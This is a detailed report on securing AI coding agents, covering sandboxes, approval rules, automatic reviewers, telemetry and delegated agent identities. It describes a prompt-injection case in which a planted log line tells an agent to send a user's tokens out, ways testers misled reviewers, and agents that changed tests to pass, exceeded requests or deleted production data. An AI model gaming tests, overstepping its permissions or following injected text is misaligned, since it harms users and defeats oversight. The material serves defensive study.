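| Approve a list of safe commands in advance | 8,016 | 46.5% |
| Sandboxed copy, with approval for each merge | 1,397 | 90.7% |
| Aegis OS with leases | 315 | 97.9% |

The comparison with asking every time overstates the reductions, since many developers already approve common commands in advance. Compared with that practice, the reductions are about 83% and 96%. Part of the reduction in the last step also comes from dropping review, because under a lease most changes reach the project without anyone approving them individually. All the sessions came from one engineering organisation, so a team with different habits might see larger or smaller reductions.

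Aegis OS also blocked all 80 attacks in Zhao's security test, on both macOS and Linux. Zhao wrote the attacks, ten for each of eight categories, and designed each category to test a particular part of the system. The attacks included reading SSH keys, sending tokens to unapproved sites and planting malicious build scripts. All 80 succeeded against an unprotected agent, but Zhao notes that this was true by construction. The result shows that each part does what Zhao built it to do. It provides little evidence of whether the system would stop an attacker who studies it and looks for a path Zhao did not think of.

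Zhao ran the same attack categories against a model of the sandboxes built into products such as Codex and Claude Code, and 68 attacks succeeded with the network on and 48 with it off. The built-in sandboxes are better than these totals suggest, because 40 of the 48 came from four categories that such sandboxes don't try to address, such as one agent overwriting another's edits or a command deleting files inside the project. The other eight better reflect the sandboxes' weaknesses. Four read credential files that the modelled sandbox had left readable, and four changed build files inside the project that another program would later run. The model hid the SSH and AWS folders, which made it stricter on credentials than Claude Code's defaults.

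The protection works only if the agent uses Aegis OS for its files and commands, so a company has to disable or intercept the agent's built-in tools. Zhao's approach also does not prevent an agent from putting harmful code in an ordinary source file. If nobody reads the change, the code runs with Alice's full permissions when she next starts the program outside Aegis OS.

### Harm inside the boundary

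Alice's agent could make the failing test pass by correcting the program or by changing the test so that it no longer checks anything. Every boundary above permits both, because both are edits to files in the project folder. Zhong and colleagues found reports of agents changing tests in this way. Of the reports that involved actual harm or a demonstrated attack, 42% described access to something outside the project, such as system files or secrets. A sandbox that confined the agent's writes to the project would have allowed the damage in the rest.

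A boundary limits where an agent's actions can take effect, but it doesn't prevent unwise actions within those limits. Deleting a folder may be what the task requires or a disaster, and the kernel receives the same request either way. The same is true of a request to a permitted server, which is why a sandbox would probably not have stopped Kiro. NVIDIA's guidance excludes inaccurate output from AI tools and treats it as the user's responsibility.

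The alternative is to make actions reversible. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a file system that holds all of an agent's changes until the user accepts them. After each command, it shows the agent which files changed and lets the agent return to an earlier state. In 11 tasks with a hidden destructive side effect, the agent noticed and undid the damage in eight. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time both with and without YoloFS, but users had fewer interruptions with it.

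YoloFS cannot undo what happens elsewhere, such as a deleted cloud database or a secret the agent has already sent out, so it asks the user before the agent reads sensitive files. In the remaining three tasks, the agent kept the harmful changes because they seemed to serve its goal, and the user had to spot them in the final review.

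## Who approves what an agent does?

A sandbox doesn't evaluate whether an action is wise, so a person or another system has to. Current coding agents support four ways to make that decision. The developer can approve or reject an action shown in a prompt. A written rule can allow or block a command that matches its pattern. A second AI model can review the request in the developer's place. An administrator can set in advance, through managed configuration, which rules and reviewers apply on the developer's machine.

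### The order in Claude Code

When the model requests a tool, Claude Code runs through a fixed series of checks. As of November 2026, Anthropic gives this order:

1. Hooks that the user or the company has installed. A hook can block the call, force a prompt, or approve the call subject to the deny and ask rules.
2. Deny rules. A match blocks the call.
3. Ask rules. A match sends the call to the developer, even if an allow rule also matches.
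4. The permission mode, a setting for the whole session. Some modes approve certain calls here.
5. Allow rules. A match lets the call run. Claude Code also lets through commands that it recognises as read-only.
6. A prompt to the developer or, in auto mode, a review by a second model.

The administrator has no step of their own, because managed settings can supply the hooks and rules and remove permission modes.

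This order gives priority to denials. If a company denies every command that starts with `aws`, neither a narrower rule that lets Alice list stored files nor a hook's approval overrides the denial.

The permission mode has the largest effect on how often Alice has to decide anything. Anthropic's *permission modes* describes six:

| Mode | What runs without a decision | Who decides the rest |
|---|---|---|
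| Manual | Reading files in the project, and read-only commands | The developer |
| `acceptEdits` | Also edits and simple file commands in the working folder | The developer |
| `plan` | Research, but no edits until the user approves a plan | The developer or the reviewer model |
| `auto` | Reading files, and edits in the working folder | The reviewer model |
| `dontAsk` | Whatever Manual mode runs, plus anything an allow rule covers | Nobody. Claude Code refuses it |
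| `bypassPermissions` | Nearly everything | Nobody, though deny rules, ask rules and hooks still apply |

Auto mode became the default on Anthropic's individual and small-team plans in August 2026. By late November it was the built-in default for terminal sessions on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

In Manual mode, Alice's agent would have asked for her approval before listing the staging databases, opening the SSH session or pushing the commit. In auto mode, she might not see a prompt for any of them. The reviewer's default rules allow pushes to the repository she is working in, and listing databases changes nothing. The reviewer's decision on the SSH session might depend on whether her company has listed staging as a sensitive system.

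### OpenAI's rules for Codex

Codex doesn't ask for approval to do anything its sandbox permits, so rules and reviewers deal mainly with requests to act outside the sandbox. A rule can allow such a request, send it for approval or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest.

OpenAI published two rules from its own set-up, the exceptions for reading from GitHub and Kubernetes. The GitHub rule covers `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which show pull requests. According to OpenAI's *Rules*, a rule is a list of words, and a command matches if it begins with those words in that order. Alice's agent could therefore read a pull request without asking. If it tried to merge one, no rule would match, and the command would need approval like any other request to leave the sandbox.

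The model can also join several commands into one line. Codex splits a simple chain and checks each part, so permission to run a harmless command doesn't extend to a deletion attached to it. It treats a more complex script as one command, so an allow rule for one part won't cover the whole script.

OpenAI writes that its rules can also block dangerous commands or hold them for approval, but it doesn't list the commands it blocks. OpenAI's *Managed configuration* gives example rules for other companies, including one that forbids `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, and another that requires approval before `git push` and `git commit`. The rule against `rm` recommends `git clean -fd` instead, which deletes files that Git isn't tracking. Claude Code's reviewer, however, blocks `git clean -fd` by default because it may discard work the user hasn't saved.

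If no rule settles a request, it goes to the user or, in OpenAI's own set-up, to Auto-review, a separate Codex agent that weighs the risk of the action against what the user asked for. Low-risk and medium-risk actions can proceed, high-risk ones need clear authorisation from the user, and Auto-review refuses critical ones. If the review itself fails, the action doesn't run.

Administrators can put their own rules in a requirements file, which users can't override. These rules can only forbid a command or require approval for it, so they can only restrict what a developer has allowed.

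### Approval fatigue

Approval prompts protect a company only if somebody reads them. People who receive many requests, nearly all harmless, tend to stop examining them, a problem called approval fatigue or consent fatigue.

NIST compares approving an agent's requests out of habit with attacks on multi-factor login. An attacker who has a stolen password sends login requests to the owner's phone until the owner taps "approve" without thinking. A coding agent can build the same habit through ordinary work, because the user clicks "allow" to keep the task moving. The agent's version may be harder to notice, because one dangerous command in a working day looks much like the harmless ones around it, while a burst of login requests at night is suspicious.

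Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. These rates don't show that users were careless, because most commands are harmless and a careful person would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents but only 3% of permission requests. This suggests that they read plans more closely, although they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design.

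An experiment in the August post is better evidence. A research vendor ran coding sessions with 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while Anthropic's automatic reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

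Fatigue explains only part of this result, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Alice would, but knowing that they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The fall from 17% to 5% also compares different people, because each tester received only one planted prompt. Anthropic sells the reviewer that outperformed the testers, but the gap is so wide that these weaknesses are unlikely to explain all of it.

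Some users turn off approval prompts. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point used the mode that skips prompts or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions started with prompts off. "Don't ask again" saves a rule for the whole repository, so one hurried answer can approve every later command the rule covers. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of users within OpenAI allowed every command beginning with `python`, which can run almost any program.

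Developers who check an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions with little scrutiny. CodeReport Global's *AI Coding Agent Permissions* (2026) describes a survey of 203 coding-agent users. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% still often approved at least one kind of action without close review. These results are self-reported, and CodeReport Global's account of them is second-hand.

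NIST mentions approved "flight plans" as one remedy. The user reviews the agent's planned actions once, instead of answering a prompt for each.

### What an automatic reviewer reads

Trębacz and colleagues explain why the reviewer should be separate from the agent. Training pushes the main agent to finish the user's task, so it may treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The reviewer only has to decide whether a proposed action should run.

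Anthropic and OpenAI give their reviewers different material. Claude Code's reviewer receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls, except simple reads. Anthropic removes the agent's own messages so that the agent can't talk the reviewer into a bad decision. It also removes tool results, because an attacker's text would arrive in them. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, Codex's reviewer receives both the agent's messages and the tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks.

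Each choice has a drawback. Claude Code's reviewer can't tell whether the agent found a job name in a real list or made it up. Codex's reviewer can check, but it may also read an attacker's text. When Anthropic tried giving its reviewer the fuller record, the reviewer did worse at catching actions that went beyond the user's request.

The staging log contains an outsider's order to send Alice's token files to a certain address. In auto mode, a separate check scans the log when it comes back and, if it detects the attempt, adds a warning for the agent. If the agent still asks to send the files, the reviewer compares that request with Alice's instruction to fix a test. The planted text can't influence the reviewer directly because the reviewer never receives the log. Anthropic also designed the reviewer never to approve sending secrets to an outside address, so Alice would have to leave auto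 mode or run the command herself.

After a refusal, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code goes back to prompting the developer after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops the current turn after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews. A developer who disagrees with Codex's reviewer can approve one exact action for one retry, but the reviewer examines it again and may still refuse.

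Auto-review removes most interruptions. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 ran within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have prompted a developer under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. After those refusals, Codex found another way in four cases and stopped to ask the user in three.

### How often automatic reviewers are wrong

| Test | Dangerous actions missed |
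|---|---|
| Anthropic, 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | 17% |
| Anthropic, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
| Anthropic, the 1,053 commands in the tester experiment | 11% |
| Anthropic with Apollo Research, synthetic attacks, after improvements | 7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic actions that went beyond the user's request | 9.7% |
| OpenAI, synthetic prompt injections, all categories | 9.8% |

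OpenAI's headline miss rate for prompt injection is lower, at 0.7%, but it excludes destructive deletions and data tampering. Trębacz and colleagues write that most of the extra misses were not serious enough to block.

The 17% is probably the most relevant figure for Alice, because it comes from real sessions in which an agent tried to do more than its user wanted. It represents about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic has since moved the reviewer to a newer model, which may do better.

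In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but misjudged what the user had consented to. For example, when a user asked the agent to "clean up the PR", the reviewer took this as permission for a force push, which overwrites the code's shared history.

Part of the miss rate is also a design choice. Anthropic's reviewer begins with a quick pass that blocks anything doubtful. On its own, that pass missed only 6.6% of the 52 actions, but it also blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones, a rate that would probably lead users to switch off the checks again. A slower pass then re-examines whatever the quick pass blocked. It cut wrongful blocks to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls but raised the misses to 17%.

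In the August post, Anthropic also reports on sessions that its safety systems had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval, against 2.4% in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than it looks because users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model did the grading.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to run 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. Even with the safeguards off, only 0.09% of attacks on average succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, so the result reflects the models' own resistance more than the reviewer's effect. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 5.83% of attacks succeeded with Auto-review and 19.03% with full access, so Codex's sandbox and reviewer together seem to have stopped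 about two thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published.

### The boundary beneath the approvals

Testers have defeated both the filters that match command text and the prompts shown to users. Anthropic warns in its documentation that a deny or ask rule for a command "isn't a security boundary around the program". Trębacz and colleagues report that human and automated testers also misled Auto-review into approving commands.

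Approvals need to be backed by an enforced boundary, such as a sandbox or a credential too narrow for a wrong decision to do much damage. Deny rules need this boundary most, because a command they fail to recognise goes on to the next check and may run, whereas one that an allow rule fails to recognise only causes an extra prompt for the developer.

Auto-review also misses harm done inside the sandbox, because it examines only actions that need approval. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that alters an installed tool that the user's editor later runs. Trębacz and colleagues add that a model deliberately hiding its intentions could make a request that looks harmless, so they don't present Auto-review as protection against such a model.

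### What administrators can fix in place

Because developers can loosen their own settings, a company has to lock the ones it relies on. In Claude Code, managed settings generally override user and project settings, including command-line options. Administrators can disable auto mode and the mode that skips prompts, and make the company's permission rules the only ones that apply.

Codex separates requirements, which bind the user, from managed defaults, which the user can change until Codex next starts. Requirements can set which sandbox modes are allowed, which MCP servers developers may connect, which files Codex may not read, and whether a person or Auto-review answers approval requests. OpenAI's published example sets the sandbox and network limits as requirements but turns on Auto-review in the ordinary configuration. The same configuration makes staff sign in through the company's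 ChatGPT workspace, which keeps their use of Codex under the company's controls and in its compliance logs.

If a company also requires the sandbox, it can reasonably let developers turn prompts off. Codex then works within the sandbox's limits and cannot request more access. But turning off prompts in Claude Code without a sandbox lets the agent do nearly everything that Alice's account can do.

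Claude Code's protection can also depend on how the developer signed in. A mod, a type of add-on, can approve tool calls. If the laptop has managed settings, or Alice uses her company's Team or Enterprise login, a mod can't by default approve a call that a deny rule or hook has blocked. Without either, it can. A session that runs on an API key doesn't count as a company login, so the old key from Alice's side project could remove this protection too. Installing managed settings on every laptop avoids the problem.

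Managed configuration applies only to the product it was written for, so settings for Claude Code don't restrict any other agent Alice installs. If the company stores Codex's requirements in a file on her laptop and she has administrator rights there, she can edit the file.

### What an approval proves

Companies also use approvals to make someone answerable for what the agent does. NIST acknowledges the appeal of this, but warns that approving requests by reflex undermines that accountability.

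A record that Alice approved a command shows that someone using her session accepted the prompt. It doesn't show that she understood the command, and sometimes she couldn't have, because the text of a command doesn't reveal what the credential behind it permits. Suppose Cursor had asked someone at PocketOS to approve the request that deleted the volume. To judge it, that person would have needed to know what the volume held and what the token allowed, and PocketOS was wrong about what the token allowed. The approval would have looked like consent to delete the production database, even though the person would probably have thought they were fixing a problem in staging.

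The responsibility an approval carries should therefore depend on what the approver could have known. If the prompt had read "delete the production database and its backups", approving it would be strong evidence of a decision to delete them. If it showed only a long script and an identifier, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever set the token's permissions and whoever designed the approval process. Alice is still responsible for choosing to run an agent and for the task she gave it, but that doesn't establish whether she intended a particular deletion. A second approver, which Amazon now requires for production access, has the same limitation if they can't assess the change either.

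When an automatic reviewer approves an action, the record may show that no person judged it. The human decision was made earlier, when auto mode was chosen, but auto mode is now Claude Code's default, so perhaps neither Alice nor her administrator consciously chose it. Anthropic tells users not to rely on auto mode in place of review for sensitive operations, which leaves the developer responsible for noticing which operations are sensitive, even though the agent may not stop before them.

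Anthropic's rules for consent in auto mode suggest a better standard. If the reviewer has blocked an action, a general "go ahead" from the user isn't enough. The user has to name the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, such as the branch that a force push would overwrite, and the permission normally covers only that action. A company could hold its own approvals to the same standard, reserve them for actions that are hard to undo, state the target and effect in plain words, and send them to someone who knows the system. Ask rules can support this in Claude Code, because they force a prompt even in auto mode. The approval would then be useful evidence later, as long as the company also records what the prompt showed.

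## How can a security team tell what an agent did?

Suppose the cloud provider's audit log shows that Alice listed the staging databases at 10:14, and a security analyst wants to know whether she or her agent ran the command. The log would look the same either way, so the analyst needs other records of the event.

Assume that Alice's agent is Claude Code and that her company has prepared well. It monitors her laptop and decrypts the agent's traffic at a proxy. It also collects agent telemetry, the records that the agent program itself emits of requests, tool calls, approvals and results. The analyst then has four records of one command:

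| Record | What it contains | Whose name it carries | Evidence of an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endpoint monitor | The start of the AWS command-line tool, the chain of programs that started it, and its network connection | Alice's laptop account | Yes, if the monitor recognises Claude Code in the chain |
| Cloud audit log | The request to list databases, the role, the access key and the laptop's network address | Alice's cloud role | None |
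| Agent telemetry | The command, the source of the approval, the duration and whether it succeeded | Alice's Claude account | Yes, because the agent program writes it |
| Model proxy | The model's request to run the command, and the list of databases that the agent sent back | Alice's laptop or product login | Yes, in the text of the exchange |

### The missing field

All four records name Alice. The cloud log names only her because its `invokedBy` field is missing. When an agent works through an MCP server that AWS runs, AWS sets that field to a value such as `aws-mcp.amazonaws.com`. AWS also replaces the network address with that value, so the analyst doesn't learn which laptop the request started from.

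When the agent uses a shell, the `invokedBy` field is absent. According to AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element*, this field appears only when an AWS service makes the request, so a program on a laptop can't fill it in. Another field, `sourceIdentity`, can record who originally took on a shared role, and it stays with the session through later calls. It would lead the analyst to Alice, but the analyst couldn't use it to tell her calls from her agent's, because both use the same session.

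A company that runs its own MCP server can have the server add a tag such as `AccessType: AI` when it requests temporary credentials. CloudTrail stores the tag in the entry for that request, and an analyst can then use the session name to find later calls. This works only if nobody has altered the server code that sets the tag. Like the `invokedBy` field, the tag doesn't cover commands that the agent runs in a shell. A token naming both the agent and the user could cover those commands if the cloud provider logged both names.

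### Linking the four records

The proxy log and the telemetry are the easiest records to connect. According to Anthropic, Claude Code can put its own ID in a header of a request to the model, where a proxy can log it, and the same ID appears in Claude Code's telemetry. A separate prompt ID links that request to all the tool calls that followed from the same message by Alice.

The agent's telemetry and the endpoint monitor share no identifier by default, so an analyst has to match their records by laptop, time and command text. Claude Code's tracing feature, still in beta, gives each shell command an environment variable that identifies the tool call behind it, which would help if the endpoint monitor collected that variable.

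The link to the cloud log is the weakest. The log would show the same network address and access key if Alice had typed the command in another window. The AWS command-line tool also adds a session ID, which might separate two terminal windows because, as Classmethod found in the source code, it is a hash of a machine ID, the terminal's name and a time. Otherwise the analyst has to rely on timing. Timing is enough for one command in a quiet hour, but AWS warns that an agent can make thousands of calls in seconds.

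If the telemetry contains the same command at the same time, the agent almost certainly ran it. Otherwise, Alice may have typed it, or the telemetry may be incomplete.

### What Codex records

Codex exports its telemetry through OpenTelemetry, a common format for logs, measurements and traces, so a company can store it with its other security records. Codex sends nothing until someone turns the export on. It then emits the following, according to OpenAI and OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration*:

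- the start of each conversation, with the model and the sandbox and approval settings
- each prompt from the user, reduced to its length unless the company chooses to keep the text
- each approval decision, and whether it came from the configuration or the user
- each tool result, with its duration, whether it succeeded and a snippet of the output
- the use of MCP servers
- the connections that the network proxy allowed or denied

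OpenAI argues that ordinary security logs mostly record what happened, such as a process starting or a file changing, and that defenders still have to work out why. In the staging log example, an outsider planted an instruction to send out Alice's token files. If the agent followed it, the endpoint monitor would show the agent reading the token file and trying to connect to an unfamiliar address. Codex's telemetry could also show Alice's request to fix a test, the command that fetched the log, the proxy refusing the connection, and perhaps the planted text in the output snippet. An analyst could then recognise a prompt injection instead of suspecting Alice of theft.

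OpenAI's security team uses these logs with an AI triage agent. When the endpoint software reports unusual behaviour by Codex, the triage agent examines the original request, the tool activity, the approval decisions, the results and any network blocks. It passes its analysis to human reviewers, who decide whether the event was expected, a harmless mistake or something to escalate. The team also uses the logs to see which MCP servers staff use and how often the sandbox blocks or interrupts them.

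OpenAI has published no figures on how many alerts the triage agent handles or how often it is wrong. The triage agent also reads tool results, so text an attacker planted for the coding agent can reach it too. Human review provides some protection, as long as reviewers look at the underlying log and not just the triage agent's analysis.

### What Claude Code records

Claude Code's telemetry, like Codex's, is off by default and leaves out the text of prompts, but it also leaves out the commands, which Codex's includes. If the telemetry were turned on with its other settings unchanged, the analyst would learn that a shell command ran at 10:14, how long it took and how large its output was, but not which command it was. A separate setting adds the command text and the names of MCP servers and tools.

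With that setting on, Claude Code also records the ID of each commit it makes through the shell. A company can use these IDs to list the agent's commits even when Git attributes them to Alice. Such a record could have identified many of the unsigned commits in the computer-checked proof project.

Each approval event records one of six sources for the decision, which distinguish, for example, a one-time "yes" from a refusal. One value, `config`, is much less informative. If Alice clicks "don't ask again", Claude Code records that click as her decision, but in an interactive session it uses the label `config` for every later command that the saved rule allows. Commands allowed by a company rule or by the permission mode get the same label. To find out who authorised a command, the analyst may have to search for a click Alice made weeks earlier.

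In a session that a developer starts, the events identify the developer's Claude account. If the developer signs in with an API key or uses the model through a cloud provider, there is no Claude account to record, so the events contain only an installation ID and a session ID. The company then has to add the person's name itself. For Codex telemetry, AWS describes two ways to do this: an environment variable for individuals and small teams, and the company's login system for larger teams. The login system gives better evidence because anyone who controls the laptop can change the variable.

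### The provider's copy

The company that runs the model can keep a record too. OpenAI's *Governance* explains that, for a company workspace, the Compliance API exports the text of prompts and responses, along with the user, time and model. Alice and her agent can't edit this copy. OpenAI ties its staff's logins to the company workspace partly because activity under any other account wouldn't reach these logs.

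Vaughan (2026) notes in *Codex CLI Governance APIs* that the exports leave out sessions that sign in with an API key, and that OpenAI keeps the audit logs for at most 30 days. Anthropic took 72 days to find its model's false tip to the Philadelphia police. A company that took as long would lose the logs unless it had already exported them. Since December 2025, OpenAI has made regular export easier by offering the data within minutes as log files that it describes as immutable.

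Anthropic offers enterprise customers a similar service in beta. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* describes a transcript of each session that Anthropic hosts, with a verified user ID and email address. The service doesn't cover Claude Code on the web or sessions that reach the model through Anthropic's developer platform, Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic says the data includes the content of web and MCP tool calls but doesn't mention shell commands, so the transcript may not include the command that listed the databases.

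### Finding agents and personal accounts

A company can't collect telemetry from an agent it doesn't know about. It can find agents by scanning its machines for installed programs and their MCP connections, as Microsoft's Defender does for the products it supports. Palo Alto Networks' *A Quarter of Innovation with Koi Agentic Endpoint Security* (2026) argues that a fixed list of agents will miss the next popular one on the day it launches. Palo Alto's product uses a language model to classify the software found on each machine. This should find new agents sooner, but the vendor gives no error rates, and the model could mistake an ordinary build tool for an agent.

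The same product looks for employees who use a coding agent through a personal account. For Claude Code, Cursor, Codex and Google's Antigravity, it compares the account's email domain with the company's and flags any session where they don't match. The rule would probably flag contractors who use their own email addresses. It could also miss sessions that use a personal API key, which may have no email address attached.

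If Alice signs in with a personal account, her company can't export her prompts and responses, and the provider may use them for training under consumer terms. The company's endpoint monitor and cloud log work as before, so Palo Alto Networks' statement that such activity "sits completely outside the organization's control" is true only of the provider's copy. If managed settings turn on Claude Code's telemetry, the events should include the email address of her personal account, so the company could detect the account without another product.

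### Signed logs

Beyond Identity's product, Ceros, sits alongside Claude Code on the laptop and records each session. The Hacker News article that the company contributed describes the process:

1. The developer confirms an email address with a six-digit code, which ties the session to a person.
2. Before the model produces anything, Ceros records the state of the laptop. This includes the operating system version, whether the disk is encrypted and whether endpoint protection is running.
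3. It records the process ancestry, meaning the chain of programs that led to Claude Code, with a hash of each program file. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes.
4. During the session it records each tool call, with its arguments and output.
5. It signs each entry with a hardware-bound key before the entry leaves the laptop. Such a key stays in the device's hardware, where software can use it but not copy it.

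An auditor can detect a changed log entry because it no longer matches its signature. This is weaker than Beyond Identity's claim that nobody can modify the log afterwards. If someone deletes a whole entry, the remaining signatures are still valid, so revealing the gap requires sequence numbers or some other link between entries. The article mentions neither. A program that had taken over Alice's account might also get the hardware to sign false entries, even though it couldn't copy the key.

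The article says these records satisfy several standards that require tamper-evident logs, naming criterion CC8.1 of SOC 2, control AU-9 of FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services) and Requirement 10 of PCI DSS (the payment-card industry's standard). It doesn't quote the standards or cite any auditor who has accepted a Ceros log, so these claims remain untested.

The claims are more plausible for AU-9 and Requirement 10, which deal with audit logs, than for CC8.1, which concerns how a company authorises, tests and approves changes to its systems. A signed log could show that an agent made a change, but an auditor would also need to know who approved it. At Bashi AI, agent sessions gave some approvals through Manji's account, so a signature would have preserved a misleading record.

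### Gaps in the telemetry

A coding agent's telemetry comes from the same program that the analyst is investigating, and it can be incomplete for ordinary reasons:

- A project's own settings file can turn off one of Claude Code's telemetry signals, unless managed settings or the developer's environment fix it. An attacker who controls a repository could therefore try to switch off the event log before the agent reads any planted instructions.
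- Codex can't send its records if it runs with network access off, unless the company permits a connection to the log collector, as OpenAI warns.
- Codex running as an MCP server, so that another program could call it, sent no telemetry at all in April 2026, according to Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Observability*. OpenAI may have fixed this since.
- Codex sends events in batches and sends the remainder when it shuts down, so a session that crashes may lose its last events.

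Telemetry also covers only the agent's session, so it can show that the agent wrote a script but not what the script did when Alice ran it later.

The endpoint monitor doesn't depend on the agent program, so an analyst can use it to check the telemetry for gaps, such as a command that Claude Code started but the telemetry doesn't include. A company that relies on a single source, even a signed one, can't make this comparison.

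### Timing and intent

Logs record actions that have already started. The deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds, and OpenAI's compliance files arrive minutes after the activity they record, so monitoring would only have helped the company learn sooner what it had lost. Logs are more useful against slower problems, such as an agent that tries several credentials over an afternoon or a stolen token that the company can still revoke.

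An analyst also has to infer why the agent acted. Suppose the telemetry shows that Alice asked the agent to fix a test and that it then read her token file. The agent may have needed the token for the task, misjudged what the task required, or followed an injected instruction. Claude Code's telemetry omits the model's reasoning, which might not settle the question anyway because a model's account of its own motives can be wrong.

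The best evidence is usually the text the agent read just before it acted. Claude Code's ordinary events don't contain file contents or command output. To get them, a company has to use the most intrusive settings available, either turning on tracing with tool content or logging the full requests to the model.

### What full logging exposes

A full log of the conversation includes everything the developer typed, and it can also hold source code, customer records and passwords from files the agent opened. Claude Code exports the full text of shell commands when command details are on, so a token pasted into a command ends up in the central log. Anyone who breaks into the log store could collect secrets from every developer. Developers may also be more careful about what they ask if they know the security team can read it.

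OpenAI records its own staff's prompts, but in its documentation it advises customers against recording theirs unless their policy explicitly permits it. It also recommends that customers restrict who can read the logs, limit how long they keep them, and remove sensitive text before storing them.

Companies can also choose a middle setting in Claude Code, recording commands and approvals but not prompts or file contents. Investigators can then tell who listed the databases at 10:14, but often not why the agent read the token file. For such cases, a company could leave the full transcripts on the laptops and collect one only during an investigation. Companies can use managed settings to keep transcripts longer than the default 30 days, but an agent running without approvals may still be able to rewrite them.

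## How could an agent get an identity of its own?

If Alice's agent had signed in to the cloud provider as itself, the analyst could have read its name in the audit log instead of matching four records by their times. Most proposals rely on delegation, in which the agent acts for Alice under its own name. In an October 2025 white paper, the OpenID Foundation, the standards body behind the login protocol OpenID Connect, argued that agents should use delegated authority instead of impersonating users, so that a service can tell which agent is acting and for whom. In comments to NIST in March 2026, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that the identity systems companies have put in place fall short of the fine-grained results that people and agents expect.

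### One delegation, step by step

Suppose Alice's agent has fixed the test and needs to push its commit. Her company runs its own code repository and its own token service, the part of a login system that issues tokens. They can support delegation through OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, a method for swapping one token for another. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's protocols, published it as RFC 8693 in 2020. The exchange works as follows:

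1. Alice signs in through her browser in the morning, and the token service issues a token for her session.
2. The agent program obtains a token of its own, which proves that it is the agent registered for Alice's laptop.
3. A program on the laptop sends both to the token service, Alice's as the "subject token" and the agent's as the "actor token". The request also names the repository and the permissions the agent wants.
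4. The token service checks both tokens, and checks its own policy on whether this agent may act for Alice in this repository.
5. It returns a new signed token that lasts ten minutes.
6. The agent attaches the new token to its push.

The new token could contain these fields (the values are invented):

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | `company-token-service` | Who issued the token |
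| `sub` | `alice` | The user the agent is acting for |
| `act` | `{"sub": "alice-laptop-agent"}` | The agent that is acting |
| `aud` | `company-repository` | The only service that should accept it |
| `scope` | `repo:read repo:push` | What the agent may do there |
| `exp` | 10:50 | When it expires |
| `jti` | `7f3a` | A unique ID for this token |

When the push arrives, the repository verifies the signature with the token service's public key, which shows that nobody has altered the fields. It also checks that the token names it as the audience and hasn't expired. It then checks three sets of permissions: the token's scope, Alice's own access, and any company rules for the agent. The agent can do only what all three allow. If Alice loses access to the repository, so does her agent. Alice can merge the commit into the main branch, but if the agent tries, the repository refuses because the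 token covers only reading and pushing.

The log entry might read "10:42, push to `fix-staging-test`, user `alice`, actor `alice-laptop-agent`, token `7f3a`". An analyst can also use the token's ID to look up the exchange in the token service's log. With such a record, Bashi AI could have refused any approval that came with an `act` field, so an agent session would no longer have counted as the second reviewer.

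This depends on how the company sets up both the token service and the repository. If a program leaves out the actor token, RFC 8693 lets the token service issue a token that names only Alice, which is impersonation again, so the company has to configure the service to refuse such requests from agents. The repository also has to read the `act` field, or it will log the push as Alice's. Hosted services often issue their own tokens and may not accept the company's.

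### Handing work to a sub-agent

Now suppose the agent starts a sub-agent to search the project's history for the change that broke the test. The sub-agent only needs to read. The agent program goes back to the token service with its delegated token as the subject token and the sub-agent's token as the actor token, and requests only `repo:read`. Both tokens name Alice as the user, and the following fields differ:

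| Field | Main agent's token | Sub-agent's token |
|---|---|---|
| `act` | `{"sub": "alice-laptop-agent"}` | `{"sub": "history-reader", "act": {"sub": "alice-laptop-agent"}}` |
| `scope` | `repo:read repo:push` | `repo:read` |
| `exp` | 10:50 | 10:46 |
| `jti` | `7f3a` | `c91e` |

The outermost name in `act` is the program acting now, and the name nested inside it is the agent that handed over the work. If an old commit message contains a planted instruction to push malicious code, the repository will refuse the sub-agent's push. Li and colleagues found that sub-agents could write outside the project whenever their parent could, so this would be an improvement.

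RFC 8693 leaves this narrowing to the token service's policy, so a careless configuration could give the sub-agent as much scope as its parent, or more. The sub-agent also needs to be kept separate from its parent. If both run inside one program and their commands share an environment, the sub-agent's commands may be able to find and use the parent's wider token.

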